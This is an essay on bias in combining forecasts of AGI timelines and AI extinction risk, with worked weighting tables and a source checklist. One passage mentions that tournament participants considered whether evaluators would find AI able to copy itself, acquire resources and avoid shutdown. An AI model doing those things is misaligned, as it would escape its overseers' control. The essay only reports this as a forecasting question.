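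A larger experiment suggests that reviewers' own theories are not the only reason they favour some results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes how Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues sent two versions of a paper on a medical trial to 210 reviewers at two journals. The versions differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers of the positive version gave higher scores for methods and found fewer errors. Forecasts of dramatic change may have a similar advantage over forecasts of little change.

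The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people's judgment from their prior beliefs. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs influenced scientists' ratings more than students'. But in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, a survey of 623 biology researchers, the most experienced were less inclined to see a relationship in an ambiguous graph just because they expected one. Knowing a field is different from having a favourite answer in it, and senior AI forecasters often have both the knowledge and the favourite answer.

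People also judge whether someone is an expert by whether they agree with him. In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans descriptions of scientists with excellent credentials and varied the position each scientist took. The Journalist's Resource reports that when a scientist described carrying concealed guns as highly risky, 80% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. It also reports that 88% of the egalitarian communitarians trusted a scientist who stressed the risk of global warming, while 86% of the hierarchical individualists trusted one who played it down.

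A gap of 57 percentage points over the same credentials is large. A similar gap could affect pooled AI estimates early, when the aggregator decides whether a company leader, an economist or a philosopher counts as an expert. But the experiment doesn't show that everyone who marked a scientist down was irrational, because a person's claims can be evidence about their reliability.

### When disagreement counts against a source

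Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who reports seeing a coyote near Berkeley, which is easy to believe. If the same friend reports a polar bear, a mistake is more likely. Discounting the second report looks like confirmation bias but is ordinary reasoning about probabilities.

The same reasoning can apply to forecasts. Suppose an aggregator thinks a source is 80% likely to be competent, and the source then gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2028. If one competent source in ten would give a figure that high, but three incompetent sources in ten would, the chance that the source is competent falls to

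0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 57%

The arithmetic is correct, but the "one in ten" comes from the aggregator's own view of AI. An aggregator who expects AGI by 2028 might think most competent sources would forecast 90%, and would raise the source's weight after seeing the same forecast.

Philosophers have debated whether this is legitimate. Adam Elga argued in 2007 that if you considered someone your equal on a question before you compared answers, you should give their answer the same weight as your own afterwards. He imagined two friends with equally good eyesight judging which of two horses won a series of races. If they disagree about 40 races, and one friend assumes that the other was wrong in 70% of them, he will count 28 errors against the other and 12 against himself. He will conclude that he is the better judge, even though he has seen no official results and the disagreements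 alone don't show who was wrong. Elga thought this was absurd.

An aggregator can make the same mistake for years by slightly reducing a panel's weight each time the panel gives a later date than the aggregator expected. The panel's growing list of "bad" forecasts then seems to justify the next reduction, but if none of the forecasts has resolved, the list only shows how often the two disagreed.

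David Christensen defended a similar position with the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. If one gets $43 and the other $45, both should be less confident. But if one gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other may reasonably dismiss it. Christensen later proposed that we should judge other people's reliability on grounds independent of the reasoning in dispute. The $450 answer can be dismissed on such grounds, because both friends accept that a share cannot exceed the whole bill. An aggregator can likewise reject a forecast that AGI is more likely to exist by 2035 than by 2045, whatever date it favours, but has no such grounds for rejecting a median of 2060.

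Thomas Kelly has objected that this gives too much credit to people who reasoned badly. If two people with equal track records look at the same evidence and one misreads it, he thinks the one who read it correctly shouldn't have to move halfway toward the other's view. He may well be right about what a perfect reasoner should do, but this doesn't help an aggregator much, because the person who misread the evidence also believes they read it correctly.

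Elga recognised that his rule applies only to people you already regard as equals. On something like abortion, opponents usually disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as an equal. AI timelines resemble this case more than the horse race. Forecasters who disagree about the date of AGI also disagree about what benchmarks measure and how quickly companies adopt new tools. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is fundamentally a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. If so, an aggregator has few neutral facts with which to judge the other side, mainly forecasts that have already resolved.

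A second problem arises even if the aggregator's view is well founded. People combine sources partly to test their own opinion, and a pool with weights that depend on that opinion can't do this. Suppose five sources give 2029, 2031, 2035, 2045 and 2060, and the aggregator halves the weight of a source that is ten years from the aggregator's own date and gives a fifth to one that is twenty years away, using the formula

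weight = 1 / (1 + (distance in years / 10)²)

| | Aggregator expects 2032 | Aggregator expects 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2040 | 2040 |
| Weights that fall with distance from the aggregator's date | 2034 | 2044 |
| Equal weights, with the aggregator's date as a sixth source | 2039 | 2042 |

With the distance weights, both aggregators would find that the published evidence lies fairly close to what they already believed, even though they started from the same five sources and their results differ by ten years. The last row shows a more honest way to include an opinion. The opinion enters once, with a stated weight that readers can set to zero, and it moves the result by only a year or two.

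Wanting to be careful is another way for opinions to affect the weights. An aggregator may think it's worse to be surprised by early AGI than to prepare too soon, and therefore examine reassuring forecasts more strictly. MacCoun explains when an uneven standard like this is defensible. Someone who must accept or reject a claim should accept it once its probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed event)

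If missing early AGI is four times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to prepare once the probability reaches 20%. MacCoun points out that this justifies a different decision but not a different reading of the evidence. An aggregator who also shifts weight towards early dates for this reason counts the same worry twice, and people who weigh the two errors differently can no longer use the estimate.

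### Equal weighting is also a choice

Weighting all sources equally removes one way for the aggregator's opinions to affect the result, but those opinions can still affect which sources the aggregator includes.

With equal weights on all five of Epoch AI's models, the chance by 2050 is 20%. Equal weights on only three or four of them could give anything from 9% to 28%, a range of 19 points, compared with 25 points between the eight raters. Three of the five models take what Epoch AI calls an outside view, extrapolating from broad historical patterns, while two build up from details such as computing power. Equal weighting therefore gives the outside view 60% of the weight because of how many such models people had published. Giving each approach half of the weight raises the estimate to between 22% and 23%.

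Some lists are even less suited to equal weights. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, another review of predictions, mentions views like those of the economist Robin Hanson to show the range of opinion, and its author granted in a reply to a comment that not all evidence is equal. This approach is sensible for an overview, but a list meant to show the range will contain more unusual views than a random sample of experts, so its plain average has little meaning.

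Equal weighting also ignores defects that the aggregator knows about. The whole brain emulation model, for example, estimates when people could run a detailed simulation of a human brain, which is only one route to transformative AI. Epoch AI's raters gave it little weight because current AI progress has little to do with brain emulation and because its projections of computing power hadn't come true. Equal weighting would give it a fifth of the total weight.

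A commenter under Epoch's forum post also argued that if brain emulation is a separate route, averaging it with the others makes no sense. Suppose bio anchors gives a 47% chance by 2050 through machine learning and the emulation model gives 25% through brain simulation. The average is 36%, but if the routes are independent and either would be enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. The reply was that many of the other models implicitly include emulation, so 60% is probably too high. Even so, an aggregator who notices the problem and keeps the plain average is choosing to lower the estimate.

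Equal and unequal weights both depend on the aggregator's judgment. An aggregator who chooses equal weights to avoid the appearance of bias should therefore publish the rule for including sources and correct known defects before applying the weights. One who chooses unequal weights also has to defend them.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

One common safeguard is to write the criteria before seeing the estimates. For AI this rarely works as intended, because anyone who follows the subject already knows the rough estimate from each source. An aggregator who expects AGI soon can write a rule that excludes surveys older than two years, knowing that the old surveys gave late dates.

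An aggregator can set criteria before seeing the results only when those results are still unknown, as with future rounds of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the AI Impacts survey. The aggregator can decide now how much weight each will get, how quickly that weight will fall with age, and what response rate would reduce it. This plan is less flexible, since no rule written in advance would have caught the Forecasting Research Institute's confusion between vote shares and probabilities. The aggregator can still depart from the plan for a defect like that, provided that the report gives the result with and without the change.

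For sources whose results are already public, changing how the aggregator thinks about them may help more. Lord and his colleagues tested two instructions meant to reduce the bias they had found earlier. According to MacCoun, telling people to be unbiased didn't work, but the bias disappeared when people were asked to consider how they would have rated the study if it had produced the opposite result.

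An aggregator can test whether a source's estimate influenced its penalty by rereading the written reason for the penalty and imagining a different estimate. For example, an aggregator might mark down a panel that gave 2050 because it "answered before the November METR report". If that penalty seems too harsh when the aggregator imagines that the panel had given 2029, the objection was at least partly to the 2050 date. The test takes a few minutes per source and needs no other people, but an aggregator who wants a certain answer can easily pass it dishonestly.

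### Hiding the estimate from the raters

Mahoney's experiment provides a small test of blinding. Reviewers who saw no results gave the methods 3.4 points, almost midway between the 4.2 from those who saw welcome results and the 2.4 from those who saw unwelcome ones. We would expect this if results push ratings in both directions. But with groups of about 13 people, the difference between the blind reviewers and the others wasn't statistically significant.

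To keep raters from knowing the answers when they judge AI forecasts, an assistant could write a one-page description of each source, covering who answered, how they were recruited, the question wording, the date and the response rate, but leaving out the answer and the name. This could work fairly well for surveys. Famous sources are harder to disguise, and the title of *AI 2027* gives away the approximate answer. Essays are harder still, because the argument shows whether the estimate is high or low even with the number removed.

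Raters sometimes need to see the numbers, for instance to decide whether a source is an outlier or its distribution is too narrow. The assistant can then disguise the direction, for example by choosing a hidden reference year, flipping a coin, and reflecting every date around that year if the coin lands heads. If the hidden year is 2040, a forecast of 2030 becomes 2050 and one of 2060 becomes 2020. A rater can still see that two sources are 30 years apart, but not which one gives the earlier date for AGI. Some physics teams guard against bias in a similar way, by adding a hidden number to their data and removing it only after they have settled on an analysis.

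### Using several raters

Blinding removes a reason to favour one side, but it doesn't make people agree about quality. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, Mahoney's reviewers had predicted that their agreement about the methods would be 0.69, but it was 0.03. Their agreement on the overall recommendation was 0.30.

Averaging several raters reduces this kind of noise. If r is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

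kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.30, eight raters give a reliability of 0.77, which is good enough to be useful. With r at 0.03, they give 0.20, and it would take about 75 raters to reach 0.7. Few teams have 75 people, so it's better to raise r by asking narrower questions. Almost all raters will give the same answer to "What share of the people invited replied?" but not to "How good is this survey?"

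Depending on which of Epoch AI's eight raters sets the weights, the models' estimate ranges from 16% to 41%. The average of the eight estimates is about 30%, and leaving out any one rater moves it only to between 28% and 32%. Averaging therefore makes random differences between raters matter much less than they would if one rater set the weights.

But this stability only reflects agreement among colleagues. The eight raters worked at the same organisation, talked to one another and mostly favoured the same model. If they shared a leaning towards models based on computing power, adding a hundred similar raters would make the average more stable but no more accurate. An aggregator would learn more from two or three raters known to hold opposite views. Someone who expects AGI in the 2020s and someone who expects it after 2050 could each weight the same list, and the aggregator would publish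 both sets of weights. If the two pooled probabilities were within a few points of each other, as they were for Epoch AI's raters on the judgments, the dispute over weights wouldn't matter. MacCoun regards arguing for one side as defensible when everyone knows that is the arrangement, and it causes trouble mainly when people think the advocate is impartial.

### Showing every defensible rule

The aggregator can also run the calculation under every reasonable rule and publish all the results, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. The new calculations below apply three pooling formulas and two sets of weights to Epoch AI's rounded figures for 2050.

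| Formula | Models, equal weights | Models, raters' average weights | Judgments, equal weights | Judgments, raters' average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 20% | 29% | 53% | 57% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 24% | 53% | 57% |
| Median | 11% | 36% | 60% | 60% |

The combined estimates from the judgments stay between 53% and 60%, so an aggregator can quote almost any of them without misleading anyone. The combined estimates from the models range from 11% to 36%. Epoch AI warned that its combined timelines for the models were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the aggregation method. The median is especially unstable because Bio anchors holds exactly half of the weight. This puts the median at the midpoint between Bio anchors' 47% and the next model's 25%, and a tiny change in the weights would move it to one or the other.

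Publishing the whole table prevents the aggregator from picking the cell that looks best, but the aggregator's opinions can still affect which rules count as reasonable. For example, the median is hard to defend for rival models, because if only one set of assumptions is right, the overall probability is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Removing the median row narrows the range to 16–29%, for a reason that doesn't depend on the resulting estimates. The cells also shouldn't be counted as votes, because if an aggregator adds five similar variants of one rule, most of the results will agree with that rule.

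The table also omits the most influential choice, how much weight to give the models relative to the judgments. The published medians were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Another commenter under Epoch's post asked how Epoch AI would weight the two, but it never combined them. As the weight shifts from models to judgments, the chance by 2050 rises from 27% to 57%, with 42% at the halfway point. Epoch AI noted that forecasters may already have taken the models into account. If they did so sensibly, the models add nothing and the answer is 57%. If they ignored the models, something closer to 42% is reasonable. Asking the forecasters which models they had read would show which is the case.

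## A worked aggregate of extinction-risk estimates

Estimates of extinction risk differ by much larger factors than the forecasts that Epoch AI's raters weighted, so an aggregator's choices can change the combined estimate even more.

The question in this example is how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered nearly the same question, but theirs also counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. These are the median answers.

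| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The extinction figures for 2100 come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. The two groups' figures differ by a factor of 8 for 2100, 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030.

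Even these two numbers are easy to misquote. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said he thought the figures for extinction from AI were 6% and 1%. Those are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause. An aggregator who relied on the interview would get a plain average of 3.5% instead of 1.7%.

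### Each rule on the first two numbers

| Rule | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the AI experts | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Three-to-one weight for the superforecasters | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Equal weights | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Three-to-one weight for the AI experts | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Exclude the superforecasters | 3% | 3% |

An aggregator can produce the second row by accident. Giving every participant one vote weights the superforecasters three to one, because they make up 88 of the 117 people. That ratio is unrelated to which group knows more about AI, and it partly reflects dropout. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

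Heavily down-weighting the experts also gives a quite different result from excluding them. At a tenth of the superforecasters' weight, the experts raise the linear pool from 0.38% to 0.62%. In the earlier example with larger probabilities, a source with a tenth of the weight changed the result only from 30% to 32%.

### Why small probabilities make the choice matter more

Two probabilities can differ by a large factor only if one of them is small. LEAP's experts give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, so no other source can give a probability more than five times as high. But risk estimates below 1% can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

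With a world population of about 8 billion, a 0.38% risk of extinction amounts to 30 million expected deaths and a 3% risk to 240 million. A planner comparing AI with other dangers would set very different budgets depending on which estimate they used.

Rounding also distorts small probabilities. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.4% but must answer in whole percentages has to write 0% or 1%, and both are far from what they believe. Rounding a date for AGI to the nearest year does almost no harm. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The answer format alone can change these figures enormously, as it did with the public's extinction estimates.

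Scoring the forecasts can't settle the matter either. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' figure will have a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts' 0.0009, both close to the perfect score of 0.

### Keeping only the best predictors of other people

The Institute had no way to score forecasts for 2100, so it paid participants partly through reciprocal scoring. Each person gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, and the most accurate predictors earned more. An aggregator could use these scores to narrow the pool. The top-scoring fifth of the superforecasters, 16 people, had a median extinction risk of 0.088%, and the top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, five people, had a median of 0.24%. Weighting the two medians equally gives a geometric mean of odds of 0.15%, about a seventh of the figure for the full groups.

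The argument for this cut is that people who understand what others believe may also have better judgment, and the Forecasting Research Institute cites some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy. But the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. The Institute notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which would help them on this test whether or not they are right about AI.

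The cut also works against anyone who holds an unusual opinion and assumes that others share it. That assumption shows poor judgment of other people's views, but it doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. The filtered figures are useful as a sensitivity analysis, but using them as the headline would mean dividing the answer by seven on the basis of an unproven score applied to five experts.

### Four months of argument

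The tournament paid participants for persuading one another, and they discussed the questions for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views.

A combined estimate is easiest to justify when each source has evidence that the others lack. If differences in evidence were the main reason for the gap, sharing evidence should have narrowed it. Karger and colleagues write that the result would be puzzling if participants had been weighing clues about the distant future by Bayes' rule, but less so if people search for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to get embarrassing feedback. They found some support for this in the most worried participants, whose forecasts were especially extreme for the long run but not the short run, and who overestimated how worried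 others were.

Some participants blame the format instead. In comments under the Institute's announcement, one recalls waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. Another doubts that written comment threads suit such complex topics and wanted calls.

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with a format that addresses some of these complaints, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants were asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the definition of catastrophe included a collapse from which humanity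 never recovers.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Much of the small shift had other causes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The Institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. But both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the shift was so small.

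The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, though it would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

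The two groups agreed more about the long run. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%, although this question also covered large falls in population or well-being. The worried group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. So part of the gap is about timing, and a question that stops at 2100 exaggerates their disagreement.

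This affects the choice of formula. If the two groups hold rival views of how the world works and one of them is roughly right, they resemble the rival models from the section on pooling formulas. The linear pool then gives the chance of extinction, 1.7%, that someone should accept if they think each group is equally likely to be right. The 1.1% from the geometric mean of odds has no such meaning here, so the linear pool is the better headline figure.

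### Newer sources, and old ones brought up to date

The tournament's figures predate ChatGPT, and many forecasters have since shortened their timelines. A survey after the tournament allows a rough correction, because participants also estimated the risk assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, respondents' median estimates rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from about 2% to 6% for AI experts.

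LEAP's experts now put the chance of AGI by 2065 at about 60%. If the tournament's groups accepted that figure and kept their conditional estimates, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would be at least 0.6 × 1% = 0.6% and the experts' at least 0.6 × 6% = 3.6%. These are minimums because they leave out any risk if AGI takes longer. They are also rough because the two groups' definitions of AGI differ and both inputs are medians.

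The most recent expert panel asked about catastrophe instead of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave unconditionally for the same threshold. LEAP recruits more widely, which suggests that the tournament's experts were more worried than experts in general. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Scientific American describes AI as one of the main existential threats that concern the movement.

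LEAP published no probability for each scenario, since the panel's 23% for rapid progress is a vote share. This aggregate therefore uses 6% for catastrophe, the midpoint of the 2% and 10% scenario figures. The tournament's AI experts put extinction at a quarter of their figure for catastrophe (3% against 12%), and a quarter of 6% is 1.5%. The result could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.5%, depending on how likely rapid progress is.

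AI researchers' answers come from the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. One version of its question, which asked about the next hundred years, had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. It matches the date fairly well, but it covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. An aggregator using this method for a real decision should substitute the answer from AI Impacts' December 2024 round. Researchers were still using the 2023 results for comparison in November 2026.

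*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. This is a reason to doubt the researchers' 5% estimate. An aggregator who gives the researchers less weight for this reason should also check how much exposure the superforecasters had to those ideas.

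### Sources that fail the inclusion rule

This example includes a source if it gives a probability that AI causes extinction by about 2100, or a figure that can be converted to one, and if its respondents were not chosen for their opinions or fame.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human researchers. The models probably learned much of what they know about this question from the same public debate, so they could count as one source at most, and even that would mostly count the debate a second time. Adding them at full weight would raise the linear pool of the four admitted sources from 2.5% to 4.0%.

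Estimates from named individuals have had the most public attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that estimates of 10%, 20% and higher spread in September after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, which drew over 110 million views. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covers one of these figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven people's estimates, taken from second-hand collections, which range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that some refer to extinction and others to permanent disempowerment. Using the midpoint where someone gave a range, the average is 41% and the median is 20%, so the pooled estimate depends heavily on which one an aggregator chooses. The list also includes only people who are famous for having a view.

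Two large studies provide no extinction estimates to pool. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, which is not an estimate of extinction risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking over 4,000 researchers what worries them most about AI. Their answers are text, and a researcher who worries more about an everyday problem could still give extinction a 5% chance.

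### The write-up

The aggregator should publish enough for a reader to redo the aggregation, starting with a list of the sources considered, including those left out.

| Source | Date of answers | Event | Figure | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Include |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Include |
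| AI Impacts researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | Include, though the event is wider |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% to 10% | Include as 1.5% after conversion |
| Sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 follow-up | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% | Exclude, chosen for their opinions |
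| Language models | 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | Exclude, likely to repeat human sources |
| Eleven named individuals | By 2025 | Varies | Median 20% | Exclude, chosen for prominence |
| Harvard event audience | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | About 50% | Exclude, chose to attend |

The second part is the weights and who set them. The down-weighted version gives each of the tournament's two groups a weight of 1. The AI Impacts survey gets 0.5 because its question is broader, and LEAP gets 0.5 because its figure depends on two guesses. Readers should know that the aggregator chose these weights by hand after seeing the figures, without a second rater.

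The third part gives the results under each rule.

| Rule | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, four sources | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Down-weighting, half votes for AI Impacts and LEAP | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Exclusion of AI Impacts and LEAP | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Equal weights, tournament figures updated for shorter timelines | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Equal weights, with language models and named individuals put back | 6.6% | 3.6% |

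Halving the weight of two sources barely changes the result. Choosing which sources to include matters far more, and the linear pool's estimate in the last row is more than two and a half times that in the first.

The fourth part is a leave-one-out check. The aggregator removes each source in turn, recalculates with equal weights, and names the source whose removal changes the result most.

| Source removed | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
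|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| AI Impacts researchers | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| LEAP experts | 2.8% | 1.8% |

The AI Impacts survey has the most influence on the linear pool, while the superforecasters have the most influence on the geometric mean of odds, as expected from how the two formulas treat outliers.

The survey that moves the linear pool most also has the widest question, so finding out what share of its 5% is extinction would improve the estimate more than debating whether to give some sources half votes. One commenter on the 2023 follow-up project suggests that extinction makes up only a fifth of AI's worst outcomes. If that ratio held for the survey, its figure would be 1% and the pool would fall to 1.5%.

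Four sources put the extinction risk between about 0.4% and 5%, with a plain average of 2.5%. The average falls to 1.6% without the AI Impacts survey and rises to 6.6% with the language models and named individuals included.

### Signs of a bad aggregate

Readers can check several things without knowing anything about AI:

- **Criteria that appear after the numbers.** A rule is suspicious if it happens to remove one inconvenient figure and the aggregator didn't use it in earlier work.
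- **Exclusions all on one side.** Suppose ten sources are split evenly around the middle and the aggregator drops four. If the reasons had nothing to do with the estimates, all four would come from the same side only about 5% of the time.
- **No equal-weight result.** Without it, nobody can tell how much the weights changed the answer.
- **No list of rejected sources.** A reader then can't notice the first two problems.

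Someone who wants a low or a high figure can get it by choosing which sources to exclude, and can give a reason for each exclusion. Dropping the tournament's experts for their ties to effective altruism, the AI Impacts survey for its response rate, and LEAP for the guesswork in its conversion leaves 0.38%. Dropping the superforecasters for underestimating AI progress and LEAP for the same guesswork leaves 4%.

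The worked example partly fails the second check. Of the five figures it excludes in the list of sources, four are higher than anything in the pool, and only the sceptics' 0.12% is lower. The reasons for excluding them may still be good, since people who are very worried about AI are more likely to attend events about it and give interviews. But readers can't rule out that the aggregator preferred low figures, so the published table has to keep the row with some of the high ones put back.

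### One figure or two

An aggregator should sometimes publish two figures. The case for this is strongest when the sources form two groups with widely separated estimates, the groups have already heard each other's arguments, and a decision depends on which group is right. The 2023 follow-up meets the first two conditions. Its groups' estimates of 0.12% and 20% average about 10%, a figure that neither group believes and that would change greatly with different weights.

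The four sources in the pool are a less clear case. Their figures of 0.38%, 1.5%, 3% and 5% are spread fairly evenly, so a single figure with a range is defensible. For the tournament alone, reporting two figures is better, because its two groups argued for months and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

Often a decision doesn't depend on the gap between estimates, so this is worth checking first. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the main existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone deciding where to send a donation doesn't need to know which group is right. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

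In other cases the two figures lead to different actions, and publishing both lets readers apply their own weights. Suppose a costly safety measure is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is too low to justify it, and the experts' 3% is high enough. If w is the chance that the experts are the group to believe, the risk is

P = w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%

and it passes 1% once w is above about 24%. A reader who is quite sure that the superforecasters are right, say 70%, should still support the measure.
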